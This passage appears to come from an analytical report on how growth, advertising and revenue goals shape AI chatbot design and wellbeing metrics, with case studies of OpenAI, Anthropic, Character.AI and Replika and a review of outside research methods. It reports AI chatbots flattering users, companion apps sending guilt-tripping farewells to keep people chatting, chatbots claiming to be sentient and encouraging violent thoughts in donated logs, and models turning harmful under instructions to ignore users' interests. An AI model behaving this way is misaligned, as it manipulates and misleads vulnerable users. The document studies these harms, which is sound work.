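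Some ChatGPT users disliked the improvement because they found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. By October, OpenAI was offering friendlier personalities and setting its staff a new growth target. A sycophancy test is most useful when a company has good commercial reasons like these to make its assistant warmer and needs to know whether the changes are also making the assistant less honest. OpenAI promised that such a test could stop a launch, but it hasn't named any update stopped this way.

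## How growth and revenue goals bear on AI product decisions

In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He also wrote, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

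Turley described a safer model as a commercial problem, and that kind of pressure could capture a wellbeing metric. The target's effect on the product is much less clear. The following month OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which was more conversational than GPT-5 and scored worse on emotional reliance. But users had been calling GPT-5 cold since August, so OpenAI had a reason to make its next model warmer even without a Code Orange. No published document connects the target to the lower score. A company can also gain daily users harmlessly, for instance by giving better answers about the news.

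Like retention, a count of daily users can hide harm to a small group. A 5% goal is about 33 times the 0.15% share of users who show possible signs of heightened attachment. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement", but it would need a different measure to tell whether the engagement was healthy.

OpenAI also began measuring how much people used ChatGPT well before it studied their emotional attachment to it. In early 2023, it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley says this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about research. OpenAI first studied users' emotional attachment in the autumn of 2024.

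That study led safety researchers to suggest that ChatGPT nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress for months, until OpenAI learned how severely some users had been affected. The delay protected engagement, even if nobody ordered the researchers to do so. The doubts were reasonable, since the study couldn't show that long use causes harm, but OpenAI could have tested a reminder on a random group of users without settling that question first.

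### GPT-4o's return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to shut down GPT-4o, the more flattering model that some users had come to see as a friend. They protested, and within days Altman brought it back for paying customers. He said OpenAI would watch usage in deciding when to retire it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

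Bringing GPT-4o back probably preserved some engagement and subscriptions. It also left the most attached users with a model that OpenAI said gave more poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-5. Removing it overnight could have hurt them too. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a close friend. A company that cared only about wellbeing might therefore have kept GPT-4o for a while and helped people move off it gradually.

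Usage was still an odd criterion for when to retire it, since the most dependent users would presumably be the last to leave.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. At the time, it said 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in 2025, the number would be 800,000. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so the 0.1% figure also understates its popularity among them. If one user in twelve was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 1.2% of subscribers.

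OpenAI lost some engagement by retiring GPT-4o, and it went ahead despite thousands of pleas to keep the model. The loss was small, though. OpenAI had already given its newer models a "friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, partly in response to people who preferred GPT-4o. Those controls may have kept many of the same users, with better safeguards than before.

### Adult content and the advisory council

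In August 2025 Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted things that would "really juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goal, such as a "sex bot avatar", Fortune (2025) reports. Two months later he announced that verified adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. He explained that OpenAI's mental health restrictions had made the product "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without such problems, according to Sherwood News.

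On the day of that announcement, OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside experts on mental health and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says their role is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. An earlier OpenAI post said they would also help "define and measure well-being", but that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". The council had no power to stop a launch it objected to.

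The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the advisors unanimously opposed the feature in January 2026. They feared that it would foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead.

OpenAI's age-estimation software was a serious problem by itself because it at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the around 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week. A stricter setting would let fewer minors through, but it would also mistake more adults for minors and lock them out of a feature meant to attract adults.

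OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's erotic content feature in early March and then shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives several reasons. Some employees thought the feature didn't fit OpenAI's mission. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of bestiality and incest. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for "relatively small upside". In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) still found no launch date.

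Altman had suggested that erotica would raise both usage and revenue, so OpenAI gave up some expected growth by shelving the feature. It also avoided a plausible harm to wellbeing. The decision is therefore one of the better candidates for the first test, a decision made for users' sake that reduces engagement. But the advisers' unanimous vote didn't change the plan in January, and by March OpenAI also had technical, legal and financial reasons to stop. An outsider can't tell whether the wellbeing objection would have been enough on its own.

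OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to offer such chats. If it publishes that research and says beforehand what result would rule the feature out, there would be a real chance of a product being blocked on wellbeing grounds. Some adults will reasonably want the feature, so the research should also count what they gain from it.

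### Advertising and the promise about time spent

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription. The test began on 9 February. OpenAI promised that ads wouldn't influence answers, that advertisers wouldn't see conversations, and that it would keep ads away from minors and sensitive subjects such as mental health. It also said it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and put users' trust ahead of revenue.

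OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, defended the ads that month by arguing that people close to a decision value relevant options if the company labels them clearly. This reasonably describes someone shopping for a product such as a tent. An ad shown when a person is ready to buy can earn a lot in a short visit, so advertising in an assistant doesn't need hours of attention the way a video feed does.

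The promise about time is narrower than it sounds, however. Advertising revenue is roughly

users × visits per user × ads per visit × price per ad

and time spent isn't one of the terms. OpenAI could keep its word and still push hard to make people come back more often or to turn more conversations towards shopping. The company has openly tracked return visits for years. And the promise came with no published figure on session length or frequency that would let an outsider see whether behaviour had changed after the ads arrived.

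*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that by October, OpenAI was using a language model to interpret what a user wanted across several turns of a conversation, run an auction among advertisers and place the ad. Longer conversations may earn more under this system because they provide more evidence about what the person might buy. That would give OpenAI a reason to value long conversations that it didn't have when free users brought in no revenue, although it has published no figures on whether longer conversations do earn more.

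The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* describes a push to win advertisers with new tools and lower prices. Lower prices increase the pressure to show more ads. If the price per ad falls by 20%, OpenAI has to show 25% more ads to earn the same amount. Hiring from Meta doesn't necessarily mean adopting Meta's metrics, and former Meta staff may know better than anyone how Facebook's metrics went wrong.

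Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the ad test began and explained why in a New York Times essay two days later. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and that ads can pay for it, and she didn't argue that advertising is wrong. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later versions might not, because the company was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override its own rules. She compared it with Facebook, which had promised users control over their data in its early years and then eroded those promises as its advertising grew.

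Part of Hitzig's case is that people confide medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to ChatGPT, partly because they think nobody is trying to sell them anything. She proposed other ways to fund free access, such as a surcharge on businesses that use AI to replace paid work. She also suggested that, if a company does carry ads, an independent body should have binding power over how the company uses conversations.

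She is making a forecast that the Facebook comparison can't prove. Google has sold search ads for over two decades without needing people to search for hours, and ChatGPT's ads may develop in the same way. But she is right that a company is most likely to break a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and OpenAI made this one when its advertising revenue was close to zero.

### What OpenAI knows about life advice

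Users ask for life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, according to an internal OpenAI document that an employee leaked to The New York Times in November 2026. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) reports that nearly half of these conversations, or roughly 7% of the total, concern relationships.

OpenAI's model behaviour team, which had also doubted the sycophantic update in April 2025, reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned that the chatbot could escalate users' emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to questions like "Will he love me again?" *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working with mental health experts on a test of how new models handle difficult relationship questions.

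The emotional reliance score does not cover these faults, because a reply can inflame an argument between partners without encouraging anyone to depend on ChatGPT. Asking for more context would probably lengthen conversations, so fixing that fault could raise engagement. Fixing overconfident predictions could lower it, because hearing that nobody can know whether an ex will come back is less satisfying than a confident answer. If OpenAI publishes results for each fault, readers could check whether it fixed only those that did not threaten engagement.

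The leak shows that staff were looking for problems and wrote down what they found, but not that managers ignored them. The Times is suing OpenAI over its use of news articles, and the employee chose what to share, so there may be other documents that put the company in a better light.

### Who pays for a long conversation

Companies differ in what a heavy user is worth to them. Suppose it costs 10 cents to serve an hour of conversation, a subscription costs $20 a month, and an hour with ads brings in 15 cents. These figures are invented, but they show how the monthly profit changes with use:

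| Hours a month | Subscriber | Free user, no ads | Free user with ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $19.50 | −$0.50 | $0.25 |
| 30 | $17.00 | −$3.00 | $1.50 |
| 120 (four hours a night) | $8.00 | −$12.00 | $6.00 |

With a flat subscription, a company earns least from its heaviest users, such as someone who talks to the assistant for four hours every night, because they cost more to serve. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected, and Anthropic introduced weekly limits that year after some programmers left Claude running almost around the clock. Both companies therefore have a financial reason to restrain the heaviest use, so limits that reduce engagement are not evidence of concern for wellbeing.

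The table leaves out renewals. If the person who uses the assistant for five hours a month has an 80% chance of renewing each month, they stay for five months on average and bring in $97.50. If the nightly user has a 97% chance, they stay for about 33 months and bring in $267, despite costing far more to serve. So a subscription company can still want people to form a habit, as long as serving them doesn't cost too much. Friar wrote that as AI systems "move from novelty to habit", use becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens OpenAI's economics.

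Without ads, each extra hour a free user spends loses money, and the company accepts the loss in the hope that the person will eventually subscribe. With ads, an extra hour is profitable if it earns more than it costs. If it earns less, the company would still prefer shorter conversations, so the effect of advertising on its incentives depends on prices that OpenAI hasn't published.

Business customers pay more directly for the work AI does. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI charges for ChatGPT Work, its product for office tasks, by usage. Such pricing rewards a company for doing more work than necessary. But an employer's administrators can cap spending, restrict the tools and review activity, while a lonely person using a chatbot has no one overseeing their use.

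Selling to businesses can also separate revenue from users' wellbeing, because the employer pays for the product and the employees use it. An employer will notice whether reports arrive on time, but it may not notice or mind that junior staff are losing the ability to write them unaided, or that they have stopped asking each other for help. So an AI company with no reason to maximize attention could still need a wellbeing metric.

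### Revenue as the north star

A memo of 3 December 2026 made time-discounted revenue OpenAI's main goal. In it, Greg Brockman also told employees to consider a project's effect on revenue more directly before pursuing it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

The change could help some users. Under the old metric of weekly users, a free user who came to ChatGPT for comfort counted as much as an accountant whose firm paid for it. A team working towards revenue has less reason to hold on to the free user and more reason to build something useful for the accountant. OpenAI had also been struggling to meet its user targets. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* (Palazzolo and Woo) reports that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was only approaching that number seven months later.

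Advertising may cancel that benefit. About 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay for a subscription, so 1.1 billion don't. If ads brought in $1 a month from each of them, OpenAI would earn $13.2 billion a year, more than a quarter of its annualized revenue of about $50 billion. A revenue target would then give OpenAI a reason to get free users to return more often.

The "time-discounted" part also matters for wellbeing. A company that discounts future revenue at an annual rate d values R dollars earned in t years at

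R / (1 + d)^t

Suppose a warmer chatbot personality would bring in an extra $10 million now but cost $12 million two years later, when disappointed users leave. The change looks profitable at any discount rate above about 9.5%. OpenAI hasn't published its discount rate, but Constantin reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. Companies that need money urgently tend to discount the future heavily. Whatever the discount rate, this calculation leaves out harm that never leads users to cancel.

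Brockman wrote in a memo that staff should resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). He attached a metric and a time horizon to revenue, but in the published excerpts he attached neither to the mission. An employee who thinks a profitable feature is bad for users can therefore argue against it but has no mission metric to cite. The memo is only days old, and no product decision has yet been reported to follow from it.

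### Anthropic's position on advertising

In February 2026, a few days before OpenAI's ad test began, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of advertising. It argued that ads would give the company a reason to maximize how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one. This is close to Hitzig's argument. Anthropic also made its case in a Super Bowl commercial that made fun of ads in chatbots.

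Anthropic gave up less by promising not to show ads than OpenAI would have. It earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers and has far fewer free users to show ads to. The promise also helps it sell to companies that don't want staff seeing sponsored suggestions beside confidential work. Its strategy has gone well commercially, and its revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. A policy that serves a company's interests can still be good for users and is more likely to last. But this one doesn't show what Anthropic would do if its interests conflicted with its users'.

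Altman called the commercial dishonest and said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wanted to reach billions of people who couldn't pay. He had an obvious interest in making this argument, but access does matter to wellbeing. A free assistant with ads may be better for someone with little money than an excellent one they can't afford.

Rejecting ads also leaves the other incentives in place, since Anthropic still gains when subscribers renew and when businesses run Claude for longer. It became a public company in November 2026, so it now faces the investor scrutiny that OpenAI is preparing for. In its February announcement, Anthropic said it might change the policy and promised to explain its reasons if it did. This is honest, but it means Anthropic can end the commitment whenever it wants.

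### Companion apps

Engagement is hardest to separate from wellbeing in companion apps, where customers pay for time with the companion. An assistant that fixes a spreadsheet in one minute instead of ten is a better product, but a companion that ends every conversation quickly is a worse one for many of its users.

In a 2025 working paper, Julian De Freitas and two colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI. The apps answered roughly four in ten with an emotionally manipulative message. Some companions made users feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret they were about to share, and some wrote as though they were physically holding the user back.

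De Freitas and his colleagues then tested these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times, partly because people who got a plain goodbye usually left. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The messages also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive.

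The result fits the earlier model of a moreish product, in which sessions lengthen as their value to the user falls. A team that tracked only messages per session would keep the guilt trips. A team that also followed users for several months might drop the crudest tactics, but would have less reason to drop the teasing ones, which annoyed people less. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of the tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

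Replika shows how a companion company can charge directly for attachment. It ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020, and many users fell in love with their companions. When it began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings, according to a former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some OpenAI employees thought supplying Replika was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to choose. The companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some harm to users had been foreseen.

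People also turn ordinary assistants into companions. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with work or study and drifted into personal conversations. One didn't notice the change until they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

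Vecchione and colleagues argue that chatbots' commercial incentives deepen this reliance. The study can't test that, because every participant already used chatbots for support and none used one built under different incentives. The study is better evidence of why people keep using chatbots. One participant couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate a service offered. Others didn't want to burden their friends. Several worried about dependence but continued because they had nothing better, so their continued use is a poor measure of satisfaction. A company that discouraged them from using its chatbot without helping them find an alternative could make them worse off.

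Character.AI, a companion service popular with teenagers, made a larger commercial sacrifice than any other company here. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November, and it limited those chats to two hours a day in the meantime. The company said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. The change removed their main reason to use the product, a far larger sacrifice than adding a break reminder that people can dismiss.

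Character.AI was facing lawsuits from parents whose children had died, as well as questions from regulators. Those pressures are enough to explain the ban, and the company didn't cite a wellbeing metric that had crossed a threshold. The ban is therefore good evidence that the prospect of liability can outweigh engagement, but much weaker evidence that a company's own wellbeing measurements can.

In October 2026, Character.AI announced it was bankrupt, Futurism reported. Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion. In early December, a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform at auction, subject to a court's approval. Character.AI says the service will continue and users' data will move with it, except the accounts and data of under-18s. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot.

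Other companion companies could take Character.AI's bankruptcy as a warning against limiting teenagers' use, or as a warning about the harms that led to the lawsuits. The order of events doesn't show which is right. The company's founders had left for Google in 2024, its legal bills were growing, and general assistants were becoming better companions, so it might have failed even if it had kept all its teenage users.

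## What outside researchers can check without legal powers

Outsiders don't need a company's permission to test its assistant with scripted conversations, read what users post in public, collect chat logs that users donate, or survey people about their lives. With permission, they can also study the company's own usage data. These approaches differ in what they reveal and in who could distort the result:

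| Design | What outsiders see | What the company controls | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests | Replies to invented users | The version that testers get | The company trains on the test |
| Public posts | What some users choose to say | Its official forums | Groups organise posting campaigns |
| Donated chat logs | Real conversations from volunteers | What the export file contains | Donors pick or edit what they hand over |
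| User panels | Users' own accounts of their experiences | Almost nothing | Researchers choose questions that favour one answer |
| Company data | Summaries of real use by many people | The sample, the tool and what it shares | The company picks friendly partners or withholds results |

### Scripted tests

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and learning features that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13-to-17-year-olds. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT in the weeks before the launch and ran the same prompts again afterward, more than 4,000 in all. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

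Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT's replies to those prompts changed as follows:

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

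With 201 prompts, the fall from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance. The drop in hotlines and the rise in references to trusted adults are each a little over two standard errors, so the evidence for the decline and for the improvement is about equally strong. The rating depends more on the level of performance than on the change. Common Sense Media expects a crisis resource in 95% of cases that involve severe harm, and ChatGPT fell short of that for suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders.

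The test can't show that the teen features caused any of these changes, because OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's default models that August. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of the two. It also didn't measure how often its raters agreed with one another.

Some changes are hard to score. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a crisis prompt contained a question, and afterwards only 13% did. Common Sense Media counts this as a loss, because a clinician would ask "Are you safe right now?" But a question is also an easy way to keep someone chatting, so a reviewer worried about engagement might have welcomed the drop. The replies support Common Sense Media's view, since the safety questions mostly disappeared while offers to keep talking stayed.

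The testers found almost no change on attachment. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", both before and after the launch. OpenAI's own August test of emotional reliance among under-18s also found no significant change, but it scored the model at 92%. Common Sense Media judged the replies more harshly because it also objects when ChatGPT implies that it has preferences or is always available.

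Common Sense Media tested the ChatGPT app rather than the model alone, so it could examine features that a score of replies leaves out. In nearly 2,000 prompts, its testers saw two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. Three-hour sessions split between several chats produced none. OpenAI didn't say what triggers the reminders when it introduced them in 2025, but these results suggest that the trigger is the length of a single chat. If so, a teenager who opens a new chat for each topic could spend all evening on ChatGPT without seeing one.

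The testers also found that during a simulated psychotic episode, ChatGPT showed two answers and asked, "Which response do you prefer?" If OpenAI trains on such choices, some of its preference data will come from people who are too unwell to judge an answer.

The test of parental alerts shows how little outsiders can learn about a product's rules. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent got an alert. When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it then updated its help page. Common Sense Media stood by its conclusion because some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, but it doesn't say how many. The test at least made OpenAI disclose a delay that parents hadn't known about.

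Benchmarks make it easier to compare companies because they put many models through the same test. HumaneBench comes from Building Humane Technology, which Rumage (2025) describes as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. ForkLog reports that all 15 models tested behaved acceptably by default, but ten turned harmful when prompted to disregard people's interests. This is weak evidence about ordinary conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. It matters more for apps that other companies build on these models, because those companies write their own instructions and could tell the model to put engagement first.

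Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) have since built a much larger benchmark from HumaneBench and 25 others, described in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. It has 809 yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it encourages human relationships. They wrote three scenarios for each question, adapted each scenario for a teenager and an adult, and ran them all on ten models, producing 48,540 conversations. In each conversation, another model played the user for six turns. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%.

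Those failure rates don't describe normal use, because the simulated user was trying to provoke a failure. A simulated student choosing between two courses, for example, keeps pressing the model to decide for them. The scores also depend on an automated judge, which agreed with the majority of expert raters in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. If the experts were right and the judge's mistakes were random, a perfect model would score only about 83%, and a real gap of nine points between two models would appear as six.

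Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also used commercial models to build the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 drafted the questions, which human experts then reviewed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol generated the scenarios. That could favour models with similar standards for good behaviour. Still, anyone can read the questions and transcripts, and outside experts can propose new questions. Neither is possible with OpenAI's reliance test.

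Openness also makes a benchmark easy to train on. GiveCare's *Judge Validation Manifest* describes a compromise for a smaller benchmark called InvisibleBench. The instructions for its automated judges stay private, but each result comes with a hash, a short code computed from those instructions. If the code changes, readers know the instructions have changed. OpenAI could do the same for its reliance score, so that readers could tell when it had changed the grader between models.

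Testers can have commercial interests too. Mpathic runs a benchmark in which psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots, but leading AI labs also pay the company for advice on improving their models, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). It would risk losing customers if it published a harsh score. That doesn't make its results wrong, and it may know more about these models than a fully independent group.

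### Public posts

Public posts sometimes reveal problems that scripted tests miss because nobody thought to look for them. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts that 89,346 people wrote on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to find recurring themes, then had a language model label every post.

Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Dai and colleagues also built a monitoring system that looks for sustained growth in a theme and limits false alarms. When run on the old posts in order, it raised an alert by October 2024, about when OpenAI first studied users' emotional attachment and half a year before the sycophantic update drew wide attention to the subject. The researchers already knew what had happened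 when they designed the system, so its next alert will be a better test. It now runs on live data that anyone can see.

The rise doesn't prove that GPT-4o made more people attached. OpenAI had added memory to ChatGPT a month earlier, which could also have encouraged attachment. People also write about what seems new or upsetting, and the forum's posts about basic use declined as ChatGPT became familiar. That decline would make emotional posts a larger share of the total even if their number stayed the same.

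Dai and colleagues found that 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 involved emotional engagement. They contrast this with a 2025 OpenAI study, which found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. The first figure is a share of complaints and the second is a share of messages, so the sixteenfold gap does not show that OpenAI understated emotional use.

The 30.5% comes from the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. People wrote 4,898 posts on the forum that week, of which 1,332 complained about the new version, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. Of those complaints, 406 involved emotional engagement. That is 30.5% of the complaints and 8.3% of all posts that week. OpenAI divides by all messages sent to ChatGPT, including requests to fix an email or explain a formula.

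Both figures can be right. If 2% of users are attached to a model, and each of them is 22 times as likely as any other user to post a complaint when it disappears, they would write 31% of the complaints. So the Reddit figure shows how strongly some people felt, but not how many of them there were. Dai and colleagues make the converse point that how often people use ChatGPT for something doesn't show how much it matters to them.

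The count of 406 is also fairly generous because it includes people who criticised emotional limits on the models, and someone can object to a limit without being attached to a model.

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 10% of Americans said they used chatbots for emotional support and 4% said they used them for companionship, The Next Web reports. Someone who confides in ChatGPT once a month and uses it for work every day counts toward Pew's 10% but adds very little to OpenAI's 1.9%, which is a share of messages. A company could therefore make emotional use look rare by quoting the share of messages, while a campaigner could make it look common by quoting the share of complaints.

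How researchers select posts can determine what they find. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit's companion communities, collected posts by searching for phrases such as "soulmate" and "can't live without". This is a sensible way to learn how attached people talk, but it can't show how common attachment is. The study also dropped 1,736 posts from two companies' official forums. These were largely announcements and moderated support threads, and a company has real influence over what people read there.

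Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people with a grievance can organise. A company that used complaint counts as a wellbeing metric would give the most weight to the people who post most, including users campaigning to bring back a model that was bad for them.

### Donated chat logs

Donated chat logs let researchers read people's conversations with a chatbot directly, instead of relying on descriptions posted on Reddit. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from just 19 people, over 20,000 each on average, for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. All of the logs came from people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Many belonged to a support group, and journalists referred others.

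The researchers read the transcripts and defined 28 kinds of message, then used a language model to label the messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or affection.

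Moore and colleagues say that such messages might prolong conversations or might appear in conversations that are already intense. Their sample can't show which is true, because it has no comparison group and they excluded logs without signs of delusion. Chatbots may be nearly as sycophantic with people who come to no harm. The labels are also imperfect. The model's agreement with the researchers was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.61 among the researchers themselves.

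Studies that recruit ordinary users lose many of them. In the data behind *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), 303 users of Replika and Character.AI answered a survey, 167 agreed to donate conversations, and 37 of those sent only screenshots. That left 130, or 43% of those surveyed. Donors also choose what to share, as *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) warns about the donated companion chats it analysed. They might omit the most intimate conversations or send only the ones that upset them.

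Asking for a person's whole history reduces this problem. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under European data protection law to get their complete ChatGPT records, then donated them. The files include the time of each message, the model that answered and any ratings the user gave. Researchers could therefore check whether people approve of sycophantic answers without relying on OpenAI, as Anthropic's staff checked for Claude.

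People who refuse to donate their data remain a problem. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) offers a little reassurance. It compared 425 people who agreed to upload another kind of record with 342 who didn't, and found that both groups had used ChatGPT about equally, roughly one conversation every four days. But all of them had already shared their ChatGPT histories once, so the comparison leaves out people who would never share them. Those people probably include some who have told a chatbot about an affair or a suicide attempt.

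### Independent user panels

A panel study asks the same people the same questions repeatedly. The *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California's Neely Center, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,965 people about social media platforms. It asks whether they have recently had an experience that affected them negatively, learned something useful, seen content they considered bad for the world, or felt meaningfully connected to someone.

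These questions resemble the ones that Béjar's team asked on Instagram, but the companies don't write them and can't drop them after a bad year. USC Marshall's *Neely Center Introduces First-of-its-Kind Social Media Index* says the aim is to let people compare platforms and track them over time. The index therefore has the stable definition that OpenAI's scores lack, and the same questions would work for AI assistants. The index also asks about good experiences, which makes it harder to dismiss as a list of grievances.

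A company can't easily game such a panel because it doesn't know who is in it. To improve its results, it would have to give people in general fewer bad experiences, which is the aim. Public leaderboards, where anyone can vote for the answer they prefer, are much easier to manipulate. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) criticises them for unrepresentative samples and systematic gaming.

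Panels share the weaknesses of other self-reports, and they don't show why answers change over time. If ChatGPT users reported more bad experiences in the autumn than in the spring, the reason could be a new model, a different mix of users or the news. Outsiders can partly address this by running their own experiments, as researchers did in the study where they paid people to give up AI for two weeks.

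### How many people a study needs

Outsiders can detect small changes in how users feel on average, but not changes in rare harms. An experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group to detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness, which is roughly the size of the effect of two weeks without AI. At $20 for each completed survey, surveying 3,200 people would cost $64,000, which a university can afford.

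Now suppose they want to know whether a new model has increased heightened attachment, which OpenAI detects in 0.15% of weekly users, by a fifth. The difference to be detected is 0.03 percentage points, or 0.0003. For a sign that people either show or don't, the variance is p(1 − p), here about 0.0015. For an 80% chance of detection at the two-sided 5% level, the standard formula comes to roughly 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference, so the researchers need

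16 × 0.0015 / 0.0003² ≈ 266,000

people in each group, or 532,000 in total. At $20 each that would cost over $10 million, even if half a million people agreed to hand over their chats and the detector made no mistakes. A panel the size of the Neely Center's would contain about three people with the sign, and a collection of 300 donated histories would probably contain none.

Surveys can detect changes more easily when they ask about something more common. If 10% of people use chatbots for emotional support, detecting a rise to 12% requires about 3,600 people in each group. But more people using a chatbot for support isn't necessarily a harm, and the most serious cases are rare by any definition.

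Researchers could learn how a harm develops by recruiting people who have already been harmed, as Moore and colleagues did. To learn whether the harm is becoming more common, they need data from the company, which has enough users and can keep a holdout group on the old version.

### Anthropic's pilot

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude. Anthropic believes outsiders had never before published independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied Claude's chat app, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Claude Code. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

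The researchers used Anthropic Insights, a tool that the company's own staff use, and never saw the conversations themselves. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The tool then groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude describes each one. The researcher gets the description of each cluster and the number of conversations in it, except for clusters that are too small, which the tool drops.

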